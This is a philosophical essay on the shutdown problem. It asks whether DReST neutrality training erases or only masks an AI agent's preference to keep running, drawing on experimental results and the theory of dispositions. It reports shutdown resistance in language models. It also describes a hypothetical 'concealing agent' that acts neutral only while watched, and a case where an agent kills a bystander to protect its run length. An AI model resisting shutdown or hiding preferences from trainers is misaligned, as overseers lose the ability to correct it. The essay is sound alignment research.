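# Whether an AI agent can have a hidden preference when its behavior is neutral in every test

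## The training method and the question it leaves open

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that pursues its goals competently and still lets people turn it off. An agent can reach most goals more easily if it keeps running, so an agent with a goal and enough ability has a reason to resist shutdown, whether by hiding what it is doing, manipulating its overseers or copying itself to another server. Experiments on language models have found mild versions of this resistance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 carried on past the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for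 GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad is not very impressed by these results, because other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply, and because the task was harmless.

One proposed remedy is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run, which raises a question as much for the philosophy of mind as for engineering. Suppose earlier training rewarded an agent for staying in operation, and the agent came to prefer longer operation for its own sake (a "continuation value"). Researchers then train the agent to be neutral, test it as thoroughly as they can, and find it neutral every time. The training may have erased the continuation value, or it may have masked it, so that the agent still has the preference but no longer shows it. If no test distinguishes these two outcomes, it is not obvious how they differ, or whether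 they differ at all.

### Neutrality about length

A trajectory is one possible course of an agent's operation, from start to shutdown, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. Making an agent indifferent between a long trajectory and a short one is not enough, because ordinary indifference is fragile, as the philosopher Thornley (2025) explains in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. If the agent's preferences are complete, which means roughly that any tie between two options breaks as soon as one of them gets slightly better, then a small improvement to the long trajectory makes the agent prefer it and gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. A small improvement to the short trajectory gives it a reason to seek shutdown. The agent has neither reason only when the two trajectories are exactly tied, which is rare.

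Thornley therefore proposes to train agents whose preferences have gaps in them. The target condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A POST agent has preferences among trajectories of equal length and none between trajectories of different length, however good or bad either of them is. Gaps of this kind are familiar from ordinary life. Someone may have no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, while firmly preferring the mint with chips to the plain mint. (By "preference" Thornley means only a pattern of choice: to lack a preference between two options is to choose between them at random.)

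Thornley argues that an agent that picks lengths at random would not necessarily resist shutdown half the time, because outside toy environments an agent never chooses a length directly. Each available action leaves every length with some probability, so the agent chooses between gambles. He proves that POST, together with some further conditions he expects competent agents to meet, implies a rule for these gambles that he calls Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its choice changes the probabilities of the trajectory lengths. One of the further conditions is that an agent will not give up anything it values to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them.

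In an example adapted from Thornley, an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in a short trajectory (probability 0.9) or 3 in a long one (probability 0.1). Resisting takes effort, so it makes one fewer paperclip at each length, 0 or 2, but the long trajectory now has probability 0.9. An ordinary maximizer compares the expected totals, 1.2 for allowing and 1.8 for resisting, and resists. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ignores the probabilities and adds up the paperclips each action yields at the two lengths. Allowing gives 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting gives 0 + 2 = 2, so it allows shutdown.

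The choice of paperclips is deliberate, because Thornley offers POST as a backstop for agents whose other goals have come out wrong. The argument is meant to hold whatever those goals are, as long as the agent has no preference about trajectory length. So it would matter if training made the agent's behavior neutral but left a continuation value in place.

### How DReST works

The training method uses a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried it on very simple agents in gridworlds, small boards that an agent crosses one cell at a time. Each board holds coins of different values and a button that delays shutdown by some number of timesteps. The agent chooses a long trajectory by pressing the button or a short one by leaving it alone.

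The agent plays the same gridworld many times over. Each run is a mini-episode, and the whole series is a meta-episode. In the *i*-th mini-episode, collecting a coin of value *c* earns the reward

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × (c/m)

Here *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen the same length in this meta-episode, *k* is the number of lengths on offer, *m* is the greatest total value of coins that the agent could collect at the length it chose, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m* makes the best run at each length earn the same reward before the discount. If the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 4 in a long run, it earns 2/2 for the best short run and 4/4 for the best long run. It would earn only 2/4 for a long run in which it took just the coin worth 2. The agent therefore still has an incentive to collect as much coin value as it can at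 whichever length it chooses.

The discount does the rest. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the factor comes out as follows in the first three mini-episodes.

| Mini-episode | Length not chosen before | Chosen once before | Chosen twice before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.054 | 0.949 | – |
| 3 | 1.111 | 1 | 0.9 |

Over three mini-episodes, an agent that collects the best coin every time and always chooses long earns 1 + 0.949 + 0.9, or 2.849. An agent that chooses between long and short at random with equal probability earns 1 in the first mini-episode and averages 1.001 in the second and 1.003 in the third, for a total of about 3.004. The gap widens with more mini-episodes. Over 32, the agent that always chooses long earns about 15.9, and the agent that chooses at random averages about 32.7.

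An agent that alternated between long and short would still do better than one that chose at random. Going long, then short, then long again would earn 1 + 1.054 + 1, or 3.054. To prevent this, the method gives the agent no memory of its earlier choices and makes all the mini-episodes look alike, so the agent cannot deliberately alternate. It has to use the same probability *p* of going long throughout, and its expected reward in the second mini-episode is then 1.054 − 0.105 × (p² + (1−p)²), where p² + (1−p)² is the probability that it repeats its first choice. That probability is smallest, and the expected reward highest, at *p* = ½. Thornley and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of lengths and any meta-episode of more than one mini-episode, every optimal policy chooses all the lengths with equal probability and collects as much as it can within each.

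A neutrality score measures how close a trained agent comes to this. It is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice among lengths, calculated by multiplying each length's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, summing over the lengths, and reversing the sign. With two lengths, an even split scores the maximum of 1 bit, a 56/44 split about 0.99, a 70/30 split about 0.88, and a 95/5 split about 0.29. An agent that always makes the same choice scores 0. The score falls slowly at first as the split becomes less even, and it is the same whether the agent leans toward long trajectories or short ones.

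### What the experiments found

Thornley and colleagues' first agents were tabular, meaning each was a table of action probabilities for the states of one gridworld. In the main example, the agents they trained with DReST reached a neutrality of 0.99. "Default" agents, whose reward was the value of the coins they collected, reached 0.20 and pressed the delay button with probability close to 1.

The stronger evidence dates from April 2026. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 held-out gridworlds. The training set included many reflected, rotated and shifted copies of a smaller number of designs, but no version of any test gridworld. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice prompts that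 describe a gridworld in words, and tested it on 1,000 more. They define "usefulness" as the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

| Agent | Usefulness in test | Neutrality in test |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DReST | 1 | 0.966 |

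The gridworld agents' choices are not close to an even split. Their score of 0.747 is an average over boards, but a constant split of about 79/21 would give the same score. The language model is much closer to even. On the 1,000 test prompts, the DReST version chose the best long option 436 times, the best short option 564 times, and never one of the three inferior options. The default version chose the best long option all 1,000 times. The pooled DReST counts would score about 0.99, but Cullen and colleagues report 0.966 because they score each prompt separately and then average. This lowers the score when the model favors the long option on some prompts and the short option on others.

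Thorstad objects that this kind of neutrality makes an agent forgo large gains. A neutral agent declines to press the button half the time even when pressing it gives access to far more coins, and adding coins to the long trajectory can make the loss as large as one likes. Cullen and colleagues do not dispute this. They measure usefulness relative to the chosen length for this reason, and they hope that Neutrality+, which they have yet to test, will make agents useful in the ordinary sense. Whether the loss is acceptable is a separate question from whether the training changes an agent's preferences.

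The default agents suggest how a continuation value might arise. They earned reward for coins and none for survival. But in the language-model prompts, the larger coin was always behind the delay button, so a model that had learned to take the larger coin would have behaved the same, and earned the same reward, as one that had learned to press the button. An agent trained for a long time on tasks where staying on leads to more reward could plausibly come to favor staying on for its own sake. This is a conjecture that the experiments were not designed to test. Cullen and colleagues trained their default and DReST agents separately and did not instill a continuation value and then try to train it out, so their neutral agents are not known to have ever had one.

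### The removed, gated and concealing agents

Three hypothetical agents go through both stages of training. The first stage gives each agent a continuation value, which we can picture as a quantity inside the network that rises when a longer trajectory is available and pushes the agent toward pressing the button. After the second stage, DReST training, each agent presses the button half the time in every test.

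In the removed agent, the second stage took the continuation value apart. Nothing in the network does that job any more.

In the gated agent, the quantity still rises whenever a longer trajectory is available. DReST training left the quantity unchanged and added a later mechanism that stops it from affecting the agent's choice.

The concealing agent still has its continuation value and acts on it indirectly. It expects that if it favors long trajectories, its trainers will notice and train that tendency away. So it picks lengths at random in order to keep running.

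The concealing agent needs to know a good deal about its own situation, surely more than a gridworld network knows and probably more than a small language model knows. The gated agent doesn't need this knowledge. The reward function can't rule out either agent, because every term in the DReST formula concerns what the agent did, namely which length it chose, how often it had chosen that length before, and which coins it picked up. All three agents earn exactly the same reward, so if training favors one, it must be for some other reason, such as that agent being easier to reach from where the network started.

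Asking the model to explain its choices would not help much either. Cullen and colleagues print some of the explanations their neutral language model gave. In one, the model presses the button because this gives it access to the more valuable coin. In another, on the same prompt, it declines because pressing "will not provide any immediate advantage". The prompt required the answer before the reasoning, so neither explanation can have produced the choice it accompanies.

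Whether the three agents differ in what they prefer depends on what a preference is, and the case does not settle that. A difference is built into the description of the case, which counts a quantity inside a network as a preference even in the gated agent, where the quantity no longer affects what the agent chooses. Someone who thinks that preferring is a matter of choosing will reply that none of the three has a continuation value any longer, and that they differ only in their wiring. Someone who thinks that a preference is an inner state that drives choice will say that the concealing agent has one, but may hesitate over the gated agent.

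### What "everywhere" covers

Calling an agent "neutral everywhere" could mean at least three things, and which agents qualify depends on the meaning.

Neutrality could mean that the agent is neutral on every input tested. This is the only version we can observe directly, and it is weaker than the numbers suggest. The 1,000 test prompts for the language model were all variants of one question. The smaller coin ranged from 30 to 50 and the larger from one more than that up to 55, which allows 315 pairs of values, with the answer options in shuffled order. Neutrality can also fail to carry over to new cases. When Cullen and colleagues trained PPO agents for a shorter time on only 34 gridworlds, without the reflected, rotated and shifted copies, the agents scored 0.846 for neutrality on the training boards and 0.524 on the test boards. With all 976 training boards, the test score rose to 0.805.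 All three imagined agents could be neutral in this sense. So could a fourth agent that openly prefers long trajectories in some situation that nobody tested.

It could mean that the agent is neutral on every input it will ever meet, in testing and afterwards. For safety, this is nearly all one could ask for. But it is an odd basis for saying what the agent prefers, because it depends on which situations the agent happens to encounter. Suppose one copy of the concealing agent spends its whole existence under close supervision, while another finds convincing evidence that its training is over and heads for the button. Only the first copy was neutral on every input it met, but the two were identical until the second found that evidence, so it would be strange to say that they had different preferences all along. Developers also cannot check this kind of neutrality in advance, because the inputs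 have not arrived yet.

Or it could mean that the agent is neutral on every possible input. The concealing agent acts neutral because it expects to be worse off if it shows a preference for long trajectories, so presumably some input could persuade it otherwise, and it would then stop acting neutral. It would be neutral on every input only if it were so suspicious that no evidence could persuade it. The gated agent only needs a gate that holds on every possible input. It would then respond to every input as the removed agent does, and their behavior would differ only if someone altered the network itself, for example by damaging the gate or training the agent further.

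A researcher can check this last kind of neutrality in Thornley and colleagues' tabular agents by reading the table. The table is more or less the whole agent, so there is nowhere else for a continuation value to be. Neural networks are different because two networks can give the same output for every input through different internal steps.

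## Preference as a pattern of choice

The simplest account of preference defines it purely in terms of choice. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X when choosing between the two, and lacks a preference if and only if it would choose stochastically. The definition differs in a small but important way from the one in his earlier blog post, *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), which used "reliably" instead of "deterministically".

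Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term for a pattern of choice, because anyone trying to build agents that allow shutdown cares only about what the agents do. He doesn't claim that people ordinarily use the word this way. In the blog post he sets aside other things it might mean, such as a disposition to feel happier at the prospect of X or to judge that X is better. So the claim that the gated agent still has a continuation value doesn't contradict him. It would contradict behaviorism about preference, the bolder view that a preference is never more than a pattern of choice. Thornley's reasons for his definition make up a good part of the case for behaviorism.

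### Reasons for defining preference by choice

Suppose the gated agent's gate holds on every possible input. Then nothing that varies behind the gate ever leads the agent to block a shutdown or give up anything to stay on. A developer who wanted an agent that allows shutdown has one, and it is hard to see how learning that the agent "really" prefers to keep running would help her further.

Defining preference in terms of choice also gives trainers something they can reward. Thornley contrasts this with honesty. Trainers who reward true answers may get a model that reports whatever they believe, and they can't easily correct this because they don't know which of their beliefs are false. But if an agent favors long trajectories in some situation, trainers can see that and add the situation to the training set. Thornley grants that this works only if the agent isn't deceiving them, so the argument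 doesn't cover the concealing agent.

For safety, the most important reason is a link between choosing at random and being unwilling to give anything up to change the odds. An agent that picks between trajectory lengths at random when offered a choice might still spend effort on making a long trajectory more probable. Thornley expects training to prevent this by instilling a general principle that if an agent chooses at random between two lotteries (gambles over outcomes), it won't give anything up to shift probability from one to the other.

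His example is an agent that fetches coffee. Faced with two identical cups, it sometimes takes the left one and sometimes the right one, and nobody has any reason to train this away. Now suppose a barista hands over one of the cups, each with probability 0.5, and the agent bribes the barista to raise the probability of the left cup to 0.9. The agent spends its owner's money and gets the same coffee. That is incompetent, so its trainers will give it a lower reward. An agent that learns to avoid this sort of waste in general will also avoid paying to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

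This is a prediction about training, and the coffee case is favorable to it because the cups are alike, so the agent gains nothing by choosing one over the other. Agents can also randomize for other reasons. An agent using Thompson sampling, for instance, chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines, by picking each with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. A commenter on the blog post objected that such an agent chooses stochastically without having the preference gaps Thornley wants. Thornley replied that an agent with a preference would reliably choose the option it preferred, so an agent that chooses stochastically lacks a preference in the relevant sense.

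That is right as a point about his definition. But the player would pay to find out which machine is best and then play only that one, so we can infer little from its random choices about what it would pay for. The same is true of the concealing agent, which would presumably use an easy, undetectable way to make long trajectories more probable if it found one.

Thornley himself distinguishes the two properties. In a footnote to *The Shutdown Problem*, he says it would be quite reasonable to define lacking a preference so that an agent lacks one only if it refuses to pay. A behaviorist could consistently adopt this stricter definition, since paying is also behavior.

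*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* proposes a rival behavioral definition, on which an agent has no preference between two options when it won't give up either to gain the other. The paper rejects random choice as the criterion. The two definitions disagree about an agent that always leaves things as they are. Such an agent would get a short trajectory if the available button delayed shutdown, and a long one if the button brought shutdown forward, because it would press neither. On the rival definition, it has no preference about length. On Thornley's, it prefers the short trajectory in the first case and the long one in the second, and in a gridworld with a delay button it would have a neutrality score of 0. Thornley objects to definitions like the rival one because some sets of options have no obvious status quo for the agent to stick with. Both definitions are behavioral, so defining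 preference as behavior doesn't determine which behavior counts.

### Revealed preference and belief

Economists have long defined preference by choice, partly because choices, unlike satisfaction, are public. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer demand on what people buy at given prices, without assuming anything about the satisfaction they get from it. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) Thornley cites as a precedent, wanted decisions between acts, rather than answers to introspective questions, to settle what a person prefers, at least in principle.

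The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only if we also know what the chooser believes. Romeo takes poison because he believes that Juliet is dead. Life with Juliet is still open to him, but his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her.

In a 2021 defense of revealed preference theory, Johanna Thoma concedes that theorists have to mention beliefs when they describe the options a person is choosing between. But she argues that they can still treat the preference itself as a pattern of choice among those options. Romeo, for example, believed he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, so his choice reveals a preference between those two.

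Under Thoma's repair, the concealing agent's random choices in tests don't show that it lacks a preference between long and short trajectories. The agent believes that pressing the button in a test gets it a longer run now and retraining later, so no test has offered it a plain choice between a long trajectory and a short one. A behaviorist can therefore say that the agent prefers long trajectories and that its trainers have failed to test for that preference.

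We now need to know what the agent believes, but its choices are evidence about its beliefs only if we assume something about its preferences. Replying to a critic who doubted that trainers could work with an agent's own beliefs, Thornley argues that we can safely assume some beliefs because an agent needs them to do well in training, such as the belief that resisting shutdown uses up resources. That seems fair for those beliefs, but an agent can get a perfect score in a gridworld without any belief about whether its trainers plan to correct it, so we can't tell from good performance whether the agent is concealing a preference or has had it removed.

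### What a hidden preference could be

Suppose somebody claims that an agent has a hidden continuation value, although it has been neutral in every test. A behaviorist will ask in what situation the agent would choose the long trajectory. If there is one, the hidden preference is just a choice that nobody has offered the agent yet, and better tests could find it. If there is none, then on this view the claim has no content.

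Thornley defines preferences by what an agent *would* choose, so an agent can have preferences about options that it never meets, and the behavioral view doesn't reduce preferences to test results. The definition surely covers choices in gridworlds with new coin values, and it seems to cover choices the agent would make if it had good evidence that its training was over. It is much less clear whether it covers what the agent would do after someone had damaged part of its network, because one could say that the damaged agent is a different agent. Thornley doesn't draw a line here, and for his purposes he hardly needs one. But whether training erased or masked a preference depends on where the line is drawn. The more situations the definition covers, the more preferences count as masked rather than erased.

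The concealing agent also fits neither half of the definition. It would choose at random while it believed its trainers were watching and reliably choose the long trajectory once it believed they weren't, so it neither chooses the long trajectory every time nor randomizes every time. A behaviorist has to either define preferences relative to circumstances or follow Thoma and treat watched and unwatched choices as choices between different options.

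Thornley's own argument against deception needs the wide reading of "would". He proposes to train agents first to choose lengths at random and then to follow a rule against paying to shift the probability of shutdown. Thornley argues that deception won't be a problem in the second step, because agents that lack a preference between different lengths have no incentive merely to pretend to follow the rule. If lacking a preference means choosing at random throughout training, this is false, since the concealing agent does that and has every incentive to pretend. If it means that the agent would choose at random in any situation, watched or not, the argument is much better. But then the choice frequencies that trainers observe in the first step don't establish that the agent lacks a preference. (One commenter on the post added that an agent could acquire the intended preferences first and later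 training could still turn it into a deceiver.)

### An agent that presses 95 times in 100

The definition also gives odd results for agents that strongly favor one option. An agent that presses the delay button 95 times in 100 counts as lacking a preference because it sometimes doesn't press it, although for most purposes it behaves like an agent that wants to keep running. The same would be true of the default agents in the first gridworld experiment, which nearly always pressed the button.

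Taken literally, the definition also rules out preferences in any agent that samples its actions using a function called softmax. A neural network that chooses between two actions usually produces a final activation for each, and softmax turns these into probabilities. If *d* is the activation for pressing minus the activation for not pressing, the odds of pressing are e^d to 1. An even split means *d* = 0, a 95/5 split means *d* = ln 19, or about 2.9, and a split of 999 to 1 means *d* is about 6.9. No finite *d* gives a probability of exactly 1, so such an agent never meets the definition's requirement of deterministic choice.

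This can't be what Thornley intends, and "reliably" was the better word. But even in the blog post, he counts an agent as lacking a preference whenever it would sometimes choose each option, so the problem returns. A behaviorist can fix the problem by setting a threshold, or by giving up the yes-or-no notion and asking how strongly an agent favors one option, which *d* can measure. Experimenters who report a neutrality score already treat preference as a matter of degree.

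The coffee argument also doesn't support the idea that a heavy leaning is harmless because it isn't a preference. In that case the agent chose at random because either cup would do. An agent that picks one option 95% of the time may still pick the other only because training stopped early, and the argument gives no reason to think that such an agent would refuse to give something up for a longer run.

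Thornley's definition can also attribute a preference to an agent that has none. An agent might always take the left of two identical cups of coffee. Some standard training methods produce such agents, because they estimate the value of each action and choose the highest, breaking ties by a fixed rule. By Thornley's definition, the agent prefers the left cup. But it presumably wouldn't pay to get that cup, and it would switch if the coffee in the right cup were slightly better. Here the agent's willingness to pay and its response to a small improvement in one option are together a better guide than how often it picks each cup. None of this need worry a behaviorist much, because each correction relies only on more of the agent's choices.

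### The bystander at the button

A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem* proposed a harder case. An agent works on complicated projects in a rich environment, and at a certain timestep it can either end its run or continue for ten more steps. Its trainers use DReST, so it does best by ending and continuing equally often. Projects go better if the agent knows from the start how long it has, so it picks a length at random at the beginning and plans around it. The commenter then adds a bystander next to the button who sometimes presses it at random, and concludes that the agent will kill him because he threatens to upset the plan.

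For example, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when its plan fits the actual length of the run and 0.5 when it doesn't, and the bystander reverses the agent's choice one time in five. If the agent leaves him alone, its average reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the effort of killing him reduces the reward by 0.04, the agent gets 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 by killing him. Half of the runs are long in either case, so the neutrality score is a perfect 1.

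Thornley accepted the point and compared it to Good's theorem. The statistician I. J. Good proved, roughly, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. By fixing the length early, the agent gives itself useful information about how much time it will have.

Over many runs the agent chooses between lengths at random, but once it has a plan and reaches the button, it always takes the length it drew. Thornley's definition therefore supports either answer to whether the agent has a preference about length, depending on whether "choices between the two" refers to the draw at the start or to the choice at the button. The agent doesn't have a continuation value, because in half of its runs it kills the bystander so that it can stop on time. But it does accept a loss to shift probability between lengths, which random choice was supposed to make unlikely. An agent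 that satisfied Neutrality+ would not kill the bystander, since doing so makes it 0.04 worse off whichever length comes about. The case shows that an agent can choose lengths in perfectly neutral proportions and still act to protect the one it has chosen. It doesn't refute the whole proposal, because Thornley also plans to train agents directly against accepting such losses.

Thornley replies that trainers could catch this by looking at the network's final-layer activations at the moment of choice. If one is much larger than the others, the agent is choosing almost deterministically at that point, whatever its record over many runs. Trainers could then correct it with supervised learning, by showing the network the output they want. Here, that would be equal activations for "yes" and "no" when the agent decides whether to delay shutdown.

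Although this check looks inside the network, it measures what the agent would choose from a given state, which is the sort of fact that a behaviorist cares about. I. J. Good's contemporaries in economics could therefore have accepted it. The final activations fix the probabilities of the agent's next action. Trainers could get the same information, more slowly, by saving the agent's complete state just before the choice, restarting it from there a thousand times and counting the choices. With a gap of 6.9 between the activations, they would see about 999 choices of one kind and 1 of the other.

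For the same reason, the check cannot detect a preference that has no effect on choice. In the gated agent, the activations for "yes" and "no" are equal no matter how strongly the quantity behind the gate responds to a longer trajectory.

Behaviorists can give a similar answer to a worry that Thornley discusses in a footnote to *The Shutdown Problem*. A neural network is deterministic, and chance enters only when a separate procedure samples an action from the network's probabilities. The worry is that this randomness is superficial and doesn't indicate a real lack of preference. Thornley answers that his definition applies however the random choosing comes about, and admits that this answer is dissatisfying. It should satisfy a behaviorist, because the source of the randomness doesn't matter on a behaviorist view.

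The proposed correction is weaker than the check. It makes the agent choose at random at one timestep, but an agent that drew a long run could jam the button an hour earlier or get someone else to guard it. Its choice at the button would then still be a fair coin flip, but it would not affect when the agent shuts down. To rule this out, trainers would have to consider everything the agent does that affects the length of its run, not just its choice at the button.

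### The behaviorist's answer about the three agents

The removed agent has no continuation value on any account. A behaviorist will say the same of the gated agent, as long as its gate holds on every input. On this view, training erased the preference in both agents, and the quantity that still rises in the gated one is leftover machinery. Cutting out the gate would make the gated agent head for the button, but changing enough of the removed agent's network could make that agent do so too. If choices after any alteration counted, every agent would have every preference, so a behaviorist has good reason not to count them, or at least to demand a principled limit on which alterations matter.

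The concealing agent has a hidden preference, because it would reliably choose the long trajectory if it believed that its training was over and that nobody would correct it. Training masked the preference, but a test that produced this belief would expose it.

The remaining version of the concealing agent is too suspicious for any evidence to convince it. It picks trajectory lengths at random in every situation it could meet, so a behaviorist has to say that it doesn't prefer longer trajectories. Thornley can accept this easily, because such an agent would never resist shutdown and he isn't making a claim about preference in the ordinary sense. Someone who thinks that preference is nothing more than choice will find this much harder to accept, since the agent chooses at random only because it wants to keep running.

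## Preference as a disposition that can be masked

A glass can be fragile for its whole existence and never break. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property that a thing shows only under certain conditions, and many of them think desires and preferences are dispositions too. A disposition is "masked" when something else stops the thing from showing it. The agent that chooses at random only because it wants to keep running could therefore have a preference that its choices don't show. The examples that gave "masked" its technical meaning are mostly about glasses and wires.

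### Finks, masks and antidotes

The obvious way to define a disposition is with a conditional. A glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. More generally, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it met that stimulus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed this "simple conditional analysis".

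C. B. Martin's counterexample to the simple conditional analysis of dispositions is an electrical wire attached to a device called an electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The electro-fink senses that a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would therefore conduct electricity if touched, even though it is dead until then. A reverse electro-fink makes a live wire go dead at the moment of contact, so the wire is live but would not conduct if touched. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that a reverse electro-fink that works quickly rather than instantly is more or less a circuit breaker.

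Mark Johnston's counterexample is a fragile glass in protective packing. The glass would not break if someone struck it, because the packing blocks the process that would normally lead from the blow to the breaking. The packing does not change the glass itself. Johnston calls the packing a mask, and Alexander Bird, who used the same sort of case, calls it an antidote.

*Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2007) illustrates the difference between finks and masks with a fire in a fireplace, which is disposed to burn the house down if it gets too hot. A sprinkler set off by a heat detector is a fink, because it puts the fire out and so removes the disposition. If the detector instead drops steel plates around the fireplace, the fire keeps its disposition but can't spread, so the plates are a mask.

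A thing can also behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks, which philosophers call mimicking. An iron pot with a grenade attached would break if someone struck it, but iron pots are not fragile. The default language model in the DReST experiments may be another example. It always pressed the delay button, but it may have learned only to take the larger coin.

An AI developer could build a fink or a mask by running an agent with a continuation value under an outside monitor. The monitor is a fink if it replaces the agent's weights with those of a neutral agent whenever the agent is about to press the button, and a mask if it leaves the weights alone but cancels half of the button presses. A record of trajectory lengths could look neutral in both cases, but we wouldn't want to say that the agent had no preference before the monitor stepped in.

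### Lewis's repair

Lewis imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. The sorcerer does nothing to it, but he has resolved that if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it stop being fragile. The glass would therefore not break if struck. But it is an exact duplicate of the other glasses from the same production line, which are clearly fragile. Lewis concludes that this glass is fragile too, because a thing's dispositions depend on what it is like in itself (and perhaps on the laws of nature), and the sorcerer is not part of the glass.

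This suggests looking for the feature of the glass that would cause it to break, such as its molecular structure. Lewis calls this the causal basis of the disposition. On his revised analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if it met the stimulus and kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. The sorcerer's glass is fragile on this analysis because it would break if someone struck it and it kept its structure, even though it would not in fact keep its structure. Lewis grants that it is more far-fetched to suppose that the glass is struck and keeps its structure than to suppose only that it is struck, but he sees no reason why we can't consider it.

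Lewis also requires B to be a complete cause, as far as the thing's own properties are concerned. Otherwise a glass with only half of what it takes to break would count as fragile if a blow would supply the other half. He thinks such a glass is not fragile until it has both halves.

Lewis's revised analysis handles both kinds of fink. A live wire on a circuit breaker has a property that would make it conduct if the wire kept that property, and a dead wire on an electro-fink has no such property until the device provides one. But the analysis doesn't handle masks. The packed glass keeps its structure throughout the blow and still doesn't break, so the analysis implies that it is not disposed to break when struck.

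Lewis answers by describing the stimulus more carefully. He suggests that a poison is something disposed to kill whoever takes it without the antidote. Likewise, without mentioning masks, we can say that the packed glass is disposed to break when someone strikes it without the packing. He suspects that the choice between the two ways of talking is only a matter of "book-keeping". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension. An unpacked duplicate of the glass is surely disposed to break when struck, and Lewis relied on this kind of comparison to show that the sorcerer's glass was fragile.

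Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen use the careful description to defend the simple conditional analysis itself. They say the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck and has only the disposition to break when struck without packing. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman instead say a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which someone strikes it. The packed glass meets this condition because most of those cases involve no packing.

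Manley and Wasserman's proposal is attractive for AI agents because it treats tests as a small sample of the choices that matter. But there are infinitely many possible cases, and nobody has a good way to weight them. Suppose an agent is neutral whenever it is observed and favors long trajectories whenever it isn't. Whether it is disposed to favor them then depends almost entirely on the weight we give to unobserved cases.

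### Desires as dispositions

According to Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, the best-known dispositional one, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes this definition in discussing whether AI agents can have desires. Views like Stalnaker's are popular enough that Timothy Schroeder, who opposes them, calls them the "standard theory" of desire.

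As the case of Romeo showed, a choice reveals a preference only if we know what the chooser believes. For this reason, Guala rejects the strict form of revealed preference theory in *Preferences* and holds that a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs.

Guala also denies that a preference has to rest on any particular kind of mechanism. Suppose pepperoni pizza once made Tony ill, and he has refused it three times since. The first time he had a gut reaction, the second time he remembered being ill and thought it over, and the third time he refused out of habit. Tony had the same preference each time, but its causal basis changed. By the same reasoning, Guala holds that hiring committees, jellyfish and robots can all have preferences, though the explanation of those preferences may have nothing to do with human psychology.

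On a dispositional account, training has erased a preference only if the agent has no basis of any kind left for it. Suppose DReST training destroys the quantity that used to rise when a longer trajectory was available. The agent might still have a habit, learned in the first stage of training, of heading for anything that delays shutdown, and it would show this habit in unfamiliar surroundings. Lewis describes a similar case, in which a glass would lose one basis for its fragility when struck but instantly gain another, and so would still break. A developer who finds that one mechanism is gone has therefore not yet shown that the preference is gone.

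In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that wanting his daughter to do well in school consists of many dispositions to act, feel and think. He is disposed to encourage her and not interrupt her homework, to be disappointed when she fails, and to make plans for her education and reject desires that conflict with it. These dispositions hold only other things being equal (he won't encourage her to do her homework if the house is on fire), and a person needs to match this profile of dispositions only closely enough. On his view, internal structure matters only because it supports the dispositions, so aliens with a completely different cognitive architecture would have desires if they matched the profile.

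Because matching a profile is a matter of degree, Schwitzgebel allows for desires that a person neither clearly has nor clearly lacks. Someone on a diet may feel a strong urge to eat a cake while sincerely planning to avoid it. We could say the dieter has two conflicting desires, but Schwitzgebel thinks we could also say they have a mixed set of dispositions that doesn't fit either desire's profile very well.

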